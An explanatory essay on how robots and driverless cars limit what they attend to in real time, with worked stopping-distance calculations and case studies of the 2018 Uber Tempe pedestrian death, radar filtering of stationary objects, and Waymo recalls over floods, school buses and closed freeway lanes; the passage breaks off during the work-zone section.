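# Restricting what a robot attends to in real time, and the hazards it then misses

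## Why a robot cannot consider everything

A robot that moves among people and obstacles works in a loop. Its sensors measure the surroundings, software turns the measurements into a picture of the scene, a component called the planner picks an action or a path, and the motors carry it out. The surroundings keep changing while the software runs, so each loop has to finish within a fraction of a second. The robot therefore cannot weigh everything its sensors might reveal. Designers choose a scope, which is the set of variables, object types, places and conditions that the system takes into account. They try to fill it with task-relevant variables, quantities whose value could change what the robot should do next. An out-of-scope hazard is a source of harm that the design leaves out or gives no effective influence on the robot's action. The best-known statement of the problem is a fable about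 a battery, but the problem also affects rescue robots in collapsed buildings and driverless cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot called R1 whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored that fact but never worked out that the bomb would move with the battery.

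Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is just starting a proof about the turning of the wheels when the bomb explodes. So the designers give the next model, R2D1, a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb also explodes.

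R2D1 may have labelled every implication correctly, but it failed because it had to inspect each one in order to dismiss it. Dennett concludes that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and selects the rest without an exhaustive check. More knowledge would not have helped R1D1 either. Suppose it had perfect probabilities for every effect of its actions, such as 0.997 that the bomb stays on the moving wagon and 0.999996 that the room contains no live elephants. It would still have to find the first of those numbers among all the others before time ran out.

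Dennett calls this the frame problem, a name he borrowed from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of logic-based AI, who coined it in 1969 for something narrower. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the narrower problem with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and moved to the garden, logic alone does not establish that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" for each property that each action leaves unchanged, which comes to nearly M × N statements for M actions and N properties. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would need almost a hundred thousand statements. Logicians eventually more or less solved this logical problem by finding workable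 ways to say once, as a default, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change.

The wider problem of relevance has not been solved. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and a program that updates only what its goal directly concerns will lose track of it. Telling the robot to check only the relevant facts helps little, because which facts are relevant depends on the job. What matters is that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, but that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant to an action's consequences, and he compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

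Unlike R1D1, a modern driving system does not prove theorems about walls. Its neural network has a fixed size, runs through roughly the same number of operations on every camera image and then stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the frame problem depends for much of its force on treating thinking as inference over stored sentences. But engineers still had to decide what should go into that fixed amount of computation, and they did so before the trip began, when they chose the sensors, the labels and the training data. Dennett describes an older version of this strategy, programs that relied on stereotyped situations, as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems an agent is likely to meet. Such programs did well while the world matched the stereotype and recovered badly when it didn't.

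### What half a second costs

Choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time. For that reason, as the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) observed, perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. For a car one can work out the price in metres. Weng and Yun (2026), in a paper on how driving networks trade speed against accuracy, give the stopping distance as

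d = v²/2a + vL

where v is the speed, a the deceleration under braking, and L the delay between sensing and acting. Take a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s². The braking itself uses 900/12 = 75 m however good the software is. A delay of 0.2 s adds 6 m, for a total of 81 m. A delay of 0.7 s adds 21 m, for a total of 96 m.

Those fifteen metres can decide whether a car hits an obstacle. If the obstacle is 81 m away, the quicker car stops just short of it. The slower car, which differs only in computing for half a second longer, covers 21 m before its brakes act. It then has 60 m left and reaches the obstacle at √(900 − 2 × 6 × 60) = √180, or about 13.4 m/s (48 km/h).

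Weng and Yun also measured the effect of delay in a driving simulator, where a small neural network steered a car through two towns. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed more than 91% of its routes in every configuration and collided in at most a quarter of them. At 200 milliseconds, it completed no more than about 8% and collided in at least 83%. Performance began to collapse at around 150 milliseconds. The suddenness of the collapse is more interesting than the exact threshold, which probably shouldn't be applied to real cars because each configuration had only twelve runs and the car also received new commands less often in the runs with longer delays.

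General-purpose AI models are slower by an order of magnitude or more. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. The car kept rolling under its last command while the model computed the next. The median time before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At 30 m/s, a car travels 147 m in 4.9 seconds. Only Astra finished the 127 m course, on its second attempt, when it kept its speed commands to 0.8 m/s or less and checked the camera 33 times instead of 13. Going slower reduces vL, the distance travelled during the delay, so a robot can consider more if its task allows it to move slowly. One trial per model is too few to rank them, but none came close to the reaction time needed on a motorway.

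Each extra thing a robot attends to adds to the delay. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that perception took longer when obstacles were closer and denser, which is when a car can least tolerate delay. Designers can reduce the delay by accepting a coarser picture. At high speed this may even improve accuracy. In *Pylot* (2021), fast, less accurate pedestrian detectors beat slow, accurate ones when the researchers graded each result against the scene at the moment the result arrived. But a coarser picture loses some things before others, and traffic lights are much smaller in the image than lanes. When Weng and Yun shrank the camera image to three-quarters of its scale, the simulated car ran many more red lights but kept to its lane about as well as before.

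### A rule for leaving things out

These costs suggest a rule. Leave a variable out when the expected harm of missing it is smaller than the cost, in delay and false alarms, of including it. In symbols, leave it out when

p × H < D + F

where p is the chance, per kilometre say, that the variable matters, and H is the harm that taking it into account would then prevent. D is the cost per kilometre of the added delay. F is the cost of false alarms, reactions to hazards that are not there, such as braking for a shadow with another car close behind.

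Cognitive scientists have formalised a related rule. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) defines the value of a simplified picture of a task as the utility of the plan it leads to, minus a penalty for each detail it contains. The planner uses only the simplified picture to compute the plan, but the plan's utility depends on what happens in the real world. If someone plans to pull a coffee table across the room without taking the couch into account, the plan works in the simplified picture, but the person falls over the couch when carrying it out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to overtaking on a highway. The driver must take account of the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but a third car, parked at the roadside, doesn't affect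 the best manoeuvre, so ignoring it saves effort without making the plan worse.

Most objects, like the parked car, usually don't affect what the robot should do. In *SToRe3D* (2026), a study of faster object detection, a planner's performance stopped improving once it received 10 to 20 of the surrounding road users. The study also counts only about three objects per frame as relevant, roughly a tenth of the total, but this is weaker evidence because the distance threshold was set to select the closest tenth. The planner result is better evidence that a robot can ignore most objects with little loss of performance. However, it reflects average performance, which an object that matters once in a million kilometres barely affects.

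The rule is hard to apply to such objects because nobody knows p. Suppose a fleet has driven a million kilometres without meeting a particular hazard. If the true rate were three per million kilometres, the fleet would still have had about a 5% chance of meeting none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to roughly three per million. If each missed encounter costs $5 million, the expected harm is between nothing and $15 per kilometre, and the rule gives opposite answers at the two ends of that range. A hundred million kilometres without an encounter would lower the upper limit to 15 cents, provided that conditions stayed the same and someone had thought to count this hazard.

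Every trip produces data on delay and false alarms, so they are much easier to measure than the benefit of including something. A designer who applies the rule honestly will therefore compare well-measured drawbacks with a guess about the benefit, and will probably decide against inclusion more often than not.

Experience can worsen the guess about what to consider. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who has mostly driven in southern California may learn to disregard ice, while a driver from North Dakota learns to look for it. Disregarding ice sensibly saves effort where ice is rare, but moving north does not by itself change the habit. In their simulated grid world, a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4, and the penalty for hitting a parked car is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. An agent with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first of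 two patches and avoids the second. An agent with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars, because its plan ignores the possibility of slipping.

The rule also doesn't specify how to find the variables worth testing. Ho and colleagues showed that people's awareness of obstacles in a maze roughly follows their formula, but left open how people arrive at the right selection. A robot that computed p × H for every candidate before each action would have the same problem as R2D1. Engineers therefore apply the rule in advance to whole classes of variables, and the robot uses the result.

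### Where a variable gets lost

A hazard can drop out at any of six points between the world and the robot's action.

1. Sensing. A robot vacuum cleaner's sensor sits a few centimetres above the floor and never registers the phone cable lying there.
2. The list of object categories. A mattress falls off a roof rack, and the car's software has labels for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but none for bedding.
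3. The region or objects tracked. To save time, a car follows only the objects near its intended path, and a dog sets off towards the road from a garden outside that strip.
4. Prediction. The software tracks a parked car correctly and forecasts that it will stay as it is. Then the driver opens the door.
5. The priority given in choosing an action. A delivery robot recognises a patch of broken glass, but its planner puts so little weight on glass that the shortest route always wins.
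6. The conditions of deployment. A manufacturer tests a robot lawnmower by day, and the owner runs it at night, when the hedgehogs are out.

R1 lost its bomb at prediction: the bomb was in its records, and the forecast left it behind in the room.

Companies that develop driverless cars specify an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which they intend the vehicle to operate. Within the ODD, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software together, does all the driving. Staying inside the ODD offers no protection at the other five points. For example, a mattress can fall onto the road at noon in dry weather.

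An input is out of distribution (OOD) if it differs from the data on which engineers trained a learned component. An out-of-scope hazard need not be OOD, since the opening car door may look like thousands of doors in the training images. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume is very likely OOD, but harmless to the system if the detector still reports a pedestrian. The training data also doesn't have to match the operational design domain (ODD), because a company can declare its cars fit for light snow after training them on very little of it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes between the ODD, the training distribution and the regions where a model makes errors.

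This matters for any safety device that flags unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found in experiments on standard datasets that very good scores at detecting out-of-distribution inputs can give a false impression of safety. They prefer to judge such a device by whether it rejects wrong predictions, and they call inputs a model gets wrong "out-of-model-scope". Their "scope" is narrower than the one defined above because it applies to a single model. Even if every model in a car worked perfectly, the mattress would still be out of scope in the broader sense if nobody had built a component to deal with it.

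The broken glass differs from the earlier cases because the robot detected it and labelled it correctly, so a better camera or a longer list of categories would change nothing. If the planner gives glass so little weight that no realistic amount would alter the route, the glass is out of scope in practice, even if the robot's logs record it. If the planner could have gone around the glass but misjudged the risk, the glass was in scope. A single trip won't show which happened, but a comparison might. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a method that adds objects to a driving scene to estimate each one's degree of relevance.

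An object that doesn't change how the vehicle drives could be harmless, or it could be a danger that the planner neglects. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) defines an object's relevance as its impact on the vehicle's driving, so both kinds of object score zero. Other researchers cited in the paper call an object relevant if failing to detect it can lead to a collision. Their definition would separate the two, but applying it requires knowing what the object could do to the car, regardless of how the planner responded to it.

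## Filters on category and motion: the Uber death of 2018 and crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the SUV's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. For about four of those seconds, the software predicted that she would stay out of the SUV's way.

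### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the SUV's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the table, "Other" was the software's label for an object it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
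|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
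| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; the SUV plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; steering around it no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The human operator takes the wheel |

The SUV slowed slightly before the alarm because it was going to turn right at the next intersection, not because of the woman.

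The software predicted where an object would go from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal typical of its category. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and counted them as obstacles only if they were already directly in the SUV's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and started again.

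The woman was in danger because she was moving sideways toward the SUV's path, but the software discarded its record of her movement each time it changed her label. When it labeled her "other", it treated her as a stationary object in a different lane. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the SUV. In both cases, it did not predict that she would enter the SUV's path until she was already entering it.

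The software had a category for pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could still have predicted a crossing from a person's measured velocity, as long as it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian. In terms of the six points at which a hazard can drop out, the sensors worked, and the hazard dropped out between labelling and prediction.

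Each of these design choices has some justification. Most things in a traffic lane do travel along it. The NTSB doesn't explain why the software discarded an object's history when its label changed, but a new label can mean that the sensors have picked up a different object, and a track that mixes two objects' positions would be worthless. The software's lack of any provision for jaywalkers is harder to defend, because Uber knew about them. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

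The fleet's record may have made this look safer than it was. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's list of earlier crashes includes no collision with a pedestrian. That record is still compatible with a rate as high as one pedestrian collision in about 17,000 trips, by the same calculation as for the fleet with a million uneventful kilometres.

### The suppressed second

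Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a rate of change of deceleration (jerk) of more than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. If the hazard was still there, the system braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

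Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because of false alarms. Needless hard braking would have endangered drivers behind the car. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The records don't show how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking, but they suggest that traffic from behind was a real risk.

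When the suppressed second began, the SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and, judging by the recorded speeds, was about 22 m from the point of impact. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s². Stopping at that rate takes 19.3²/14, or about 27 m, so the system could no longer prevent the collision within its limit. The SUV could brake harder. Police tests measured its full braking on that road at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take time to reach full force, but full braking would at least have made the impact much slower.

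Removing the delay alone would have achieved less because of the limit on jerk. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, if the system had started braking at once within its limits, the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been a little over 20 mph. The four seconds of wrong predictions therefore did more harm than the one second of suppressed braking.

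The system relied on the operator to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. It gave her no signal when suppression began. The alarm sounded only when suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

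Uber had reason to doubt the assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it checked the in-car videos infrequently. In the autumn of 2017, it also went from two people per car to one, so the remaining operator had to log unusual events as well as watch the road. The NTSB cites research on "automation complacency" which found that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as the failures become rarer, so this part of a test driver's job gets harder as the software improves.

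The Volvo had another safeguard, a factory-installed automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

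### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. Toxicology tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in the pedestrian's blood.

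This statement omits the software's faults, although the NTSB criticises them elsewhere in its findings. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system is bound to fail sometimes, so what matters is whether other safeguards catch the failure. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash. But it also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If that is right, putting the operator first among the causes is somewhat misleading, since Uber had made her almost the only safeguard and given her a task that people do badly.

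### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then its software could predict that pedestrians would cross at any point on the road, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of an impact, and raised the jerk limit. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

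Keeping the history is probably the more valuable of the two changes to prediction. A crossing goal for pedestrians helps only when the software recognises a pedestrian, and in this case it hadn't. The history would also show the sideways movement of a runaway shopping trolley or an animal that the software couldn't classify.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the new software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber said this would have prevented the crash. The result is plausible, but Uber was testing its own software on the case its engineers had most reason to fix. The new version also contained other changes, so the test can't show which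 change made the difference.

Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 m from 25 mph and about 29 m from 45 mph. At 45 mph, the system would have to decide whether to brake much further ahead, with less evidence, and Uber's report does not show how many false alarms that would cause.

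### Why radar discards things that stand still

Uber's software made an error in categorizing an object. Radar software in driver-assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, often filters by motion instead and discards stationary objects.

A radar measures how fast each reflecting point is approaching or receding. If a car is doing 30 m/s, a fire engine parked straight ahead approaches at 30 m/s, and so do the sign over the road and the manhole cover in front of it. To find out what is moving, the software subtracts the car's own motion:

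v_comp = v_Doppler − v_car × cos φ

where v_Doppler is the measured speed of approach and φ is the angle between the point's direction and straight ahead. For the fire engine, the sign and the manhole cover alike, the result is zero. Brühl, Glönkler and colleagues (2025), in *SAFERad*, a study of radar for automated parking by engineers at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describe a filter that keeps only points with a v_comp of at least 0.5 m/s. Most car radars can distinguish speeds about 0.25 m/s apart, and the rest of the margin allows for errors in the measurement of the car's own motion.

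Such a filter is attractive because nearly everything that stands still beside, above or on a road is harmless. Many radars measure height poorly, so they can't easily tell a sign above the lane from a lorry stopped in it. A car that braked for every stationary object its radar detected would be unusable on a motorway.

Such a filter can also remove people who are moving. Radar measures only the part of a movement towards or away from it. Someone walking straight across the road at 1.4 m/s, and positioned at an angle φ from straight ahead of the radar, has a v_comp of 1.4 × sin φ. This stays below 0.5 m/s until φ reaches about 21 degrees, so a pedestrian crossing directly in front of the car can look stationary. Nothing suggests that this happened in Tempe, where the radar was the first sensor to detect the woman.

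Federal investigations of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles have found problems with driver attention, although the motion filter is a popular explanation. In January 2018, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a fire engine parked on a motorway in Culver City, California. A motion filter would discard such an object, but the NTSB determined that the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, as in an earlier crash in Williston, Florida. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, later investigated Autopilot after a series of crashes at emergency scenes and, like the NTSB, concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged.

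These conclusions concern the driver's attention, and the role of the radar filter remains conjecture. To show that the filter contributed to a particular crash, investigators would need the unfiltered radar data and evidence that the software had removed the fire engine's reflections. They would also have to show why the camera didn't trigger the brakes. The two explanations could both be true, since an attentive driver matters most when the car isn't going to brake. According to the NTSB, NHTSA still had no required safety standards for collision warning or automatic emergency braking in 2019.

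### Filtering by what the car could hit

If a filter has to discard most of the data, it could at least be more lenient where a mistake would hurt someone. Brühl and colleagues apply this idea to another common filter, which removes weak reflections. Most weak reflections are noise, but pedestrians also reflect weakly. Their method gives every radar point a criticality score between 0 and 1, the product of three factors:

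criticality = speed factor × path factor × distance factor

The speed factor is the square of the speed at which the car would hit the point, divided by the square of 30 km/h, the highest speed considered. The path factor is 1 within the strip the car plans to drive over in the next three seconds, and falls to 0 over the two metres on either side. The distance factor increases with the speed the car would still have at the point if it braked immediately. The factors are multiplied, so a point scores zero if any factor is zero.

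When a point scores above a threshold, the software draws a small circle around it and, for the next five radar scans, keeps every reflection inside it, however weak. The circle's radius grows from 0.2 m to 1 m in case the object is walking. The software then groups neighbouring points into clusters, the first step towards recognising an object.

The test recordings, 4.45 hours of driving from a public dataset, contained no situation in which the car was about to hit anyone. Brühl and colleagues therefore simulated a change in the car's planned path so that it led into a pedestrian or cyclist, and counted the radar points on that person as critical. With a medium filter on weak reflections, only 7% of the critical points ended up in a cluster, compared with 77% with their method. Their method also did better than relaxing the filter. The mildest ordinary filter kept 9.3% of all points and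 clustered 32% of the critical ones, while the strictest filter combined with the new method kept 6.8% and clustered 76%.

The method found 95% of the critical points, but only 3.7% of the points it flagged were critical. The second figure understates how many flagged points were useful, because they also include walls and posts that a car should avoid, and the dataset doesn't separate these from noise. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how often a car using the method would brake unnecessarily, and whether the method could replace an ordinary filter depends on that rate.

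The method would not have prevented the crashes described above either. As described, it lifts the filter on weak reflections but not the one on stationary objects, so a parked fire engine would still be filtered out if the motion filter were on. The score depends on the car's planned path and not on where the object is going, so a pedestrian walking towards the path scores zero while still more than about two metres from its edge. Brühl and colleagues also tried a score based on the object's own speed. It flagged more than twice as many points, but brought 82% of the critical ones into clusters and reliably picked out pedestrians walking outside the planned path.

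### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A more radical remedy is to check only whether something is in the way, not what it is. Much current software can't do this. According to *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), mainstream methods for mapping the space around a car tend to force unfamiliar objects into known categories. *LOC* (2025) adds that such models are often overconfident about unknown objects, and argues that detecting these objects matters more for driving than fine classification.

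*TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a model from the self-driving company Waabi, replaces the list of categories with a distinction between surfaces a car can drive on and things that block its path. Much of the training material comes directly from the sensors. If a laser pulse returns from 40 m away, the space up to 40 m is empty and the space just behind that point is occupied. To separate obstacles from road, the software fits a flat ground surface to each patch of the surroundings and measures how far each laser point lies above it. Where this is unreliable, as with small objects close to the ground, it uses estimates of depth and surface angle from the camera image. Radar supplies information about speed. The trained model can estimate whether any point in space will be occupied at a given moment, whether an obstacle will occupy it, and how fast that obstacle is moving.

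The last of these matters most for a case like Tempe. Uber's software could already detect objects without naming them, and 5.2 seconds before the impact it labelled the woman "other". The label didn't help her because the software assumed that unnamed objects would stand still. A model such as *TriO* would have to predict her movement correctly without knowing that she was a person, which means giving up some useful information. A child and a dustbin at the kerb can be the same height and equally still, but only the child is likely to run into the road. It therefore makes more sense to add such a model to a classifier than to replace the classifier with it.

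Three-dimensional detection of unknown objects has received limited attention, according to *DDStereo* (2026). Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent measurement in *DriveOSS*. They drove a car with a laser scanner and six cameras past ladders, office chairs, shopping trolleys and similar objects on or beside real roads, in clear weather, rain and snow, and at night. They tested whether models trained on only 19 familiar categories could pick out the laser points that belonged to anything else.

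The best model, set to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, also flagged 33% of the points on familiar things. An average scan contained only about 300 points on unknown objects, so the false detections far outnumbered the correct ones. In a related test, Yan and colleagues measured the overlap between the area each model marked as unknown and the area that really was unknown. The best model scored 1.07%, where 100% would be a perfect match. Adding camera images gave no consistent improvement. The best model needed 68 milliseconds per scan on a powerful graphics card, so under the earlier rule for leaving things out, the main drawback of including unknown objects was false alarms rather than delay.

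These research models processed one scan at a time. A company's car would do better if it combined several scans, because random errors tend to come and go while a ladder stays where it is. The test also covered only models designed to detect unfamiliar objects, so the poor scores don't count against the approach in *TriO*, which detects anything that rises above the road. That approach would miss a hole, however, because a hole doesn't rise above the road.

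## Hazards given too little weight: Waymo's floods, work zones and school buses

On 20 April 2026 a driverless taxi detected standing water in its lane, slowed down and drove on. The taxi belonged to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued recalls over stopped school buses, closed freeway lanes and flooded roads. In several of the incidents behind these recalls, the car had detected the hazard and even begun to respond before driving on.

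Waymo owns all the cars in these recalls, so it changes their software or restricts where they drive, without taking them to a garage. It reports each defect to NHTSA, the federal regulator, but left the field for the cause on the report form blank for the floods, the school buses and the first recall over freeway lanes. In the reports, Waymo describes what the cars did and, for the buses, partly why, but not how the software weighs one hazard against another.

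### Water on a 40 mph road

The car in the April incident was empty and on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at a lower speed. The flooded section was impassable. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for potentially untraversable water on faster roads.

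Slowing down is usually a sensible response when a car is unsure about something on the road. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors time to collect more evidence, whereas stopping for every wet patch would risk rear-end collisions. With water, though, the extra time may not help much, because a camera still can't measure the depth of a muddy flood after viewing its surface for two more seconds.

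A version of the earlier rule for leaving things out applies here. The car should stop when

q × H > C

where q is the chance that the water is too deep, H is the harm of driving into deep water, and C is the cost of stopping for water that turns out to be shallow. Suppose a needless stop costs $20 in delay and risk from behind, and driving into deep water costs $20,000. The car should then stop whenever q is above one in a thousand. These figures are invented, but most plausible ones give a low threshold because the two harms are so unequal. If the software had already flagged the water as possibly impassable, q was probably well above it.

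Waymo's first remedy only narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars are permitted to drive. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. This works at once, but nothing in the report suggests that a car that met the same water anyway would respond differently. The remedy works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be, and a weather forecast won't predict a burst water main on a dry day.

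Waymo told NHTSA that it was developing a final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas that same month because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests the April restrictions were too narrow.

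### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers must wait. From September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained this defect, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), more fully than the other two. Its software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In these incidents, the software determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it on. The aim was reasonable, since a driverless taxi can delay a bus or, more dangerously, an ambulance, but the software put that aim ahead of the duty to wait.

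The features had been in the software earlier without causing this behaviour. It began with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car correctly waiting for a bus as an obstruction. The new prediction method may well have been better on average than the old one. The problem came from combining the new predictions with an old rule about giving way, so an engineer who tested only the prediction method could have missed it.

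In Waymo's first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated the whole fleet so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

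The violations continued in Austin, where the school district recorded 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. At least five came after Waymo told the district it had issued a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

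That doesn't necessarily mean the fix failed, because the two periods differ greatly in length. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and 51 weeks between the end of the update and the query. Even after subtracting about 13 weeks of school holidays from the later period, a fix that prevented nearly four-fifths of the violations could still leave most of the known cases there. The later violations may also have other causes. In its original investigation, NHTSA counted any passing of a bus with its stop arm out, including cases where the car never slowed, and the change to the priority order would not necessarily help with those.

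Waymo responds that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the authorities act on it. A better test would compare the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally before and after the update. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, so the company evidently considers such rates relevant.

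### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeways to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first recorded entries into closed work zones were in Phoenix the following April, when one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

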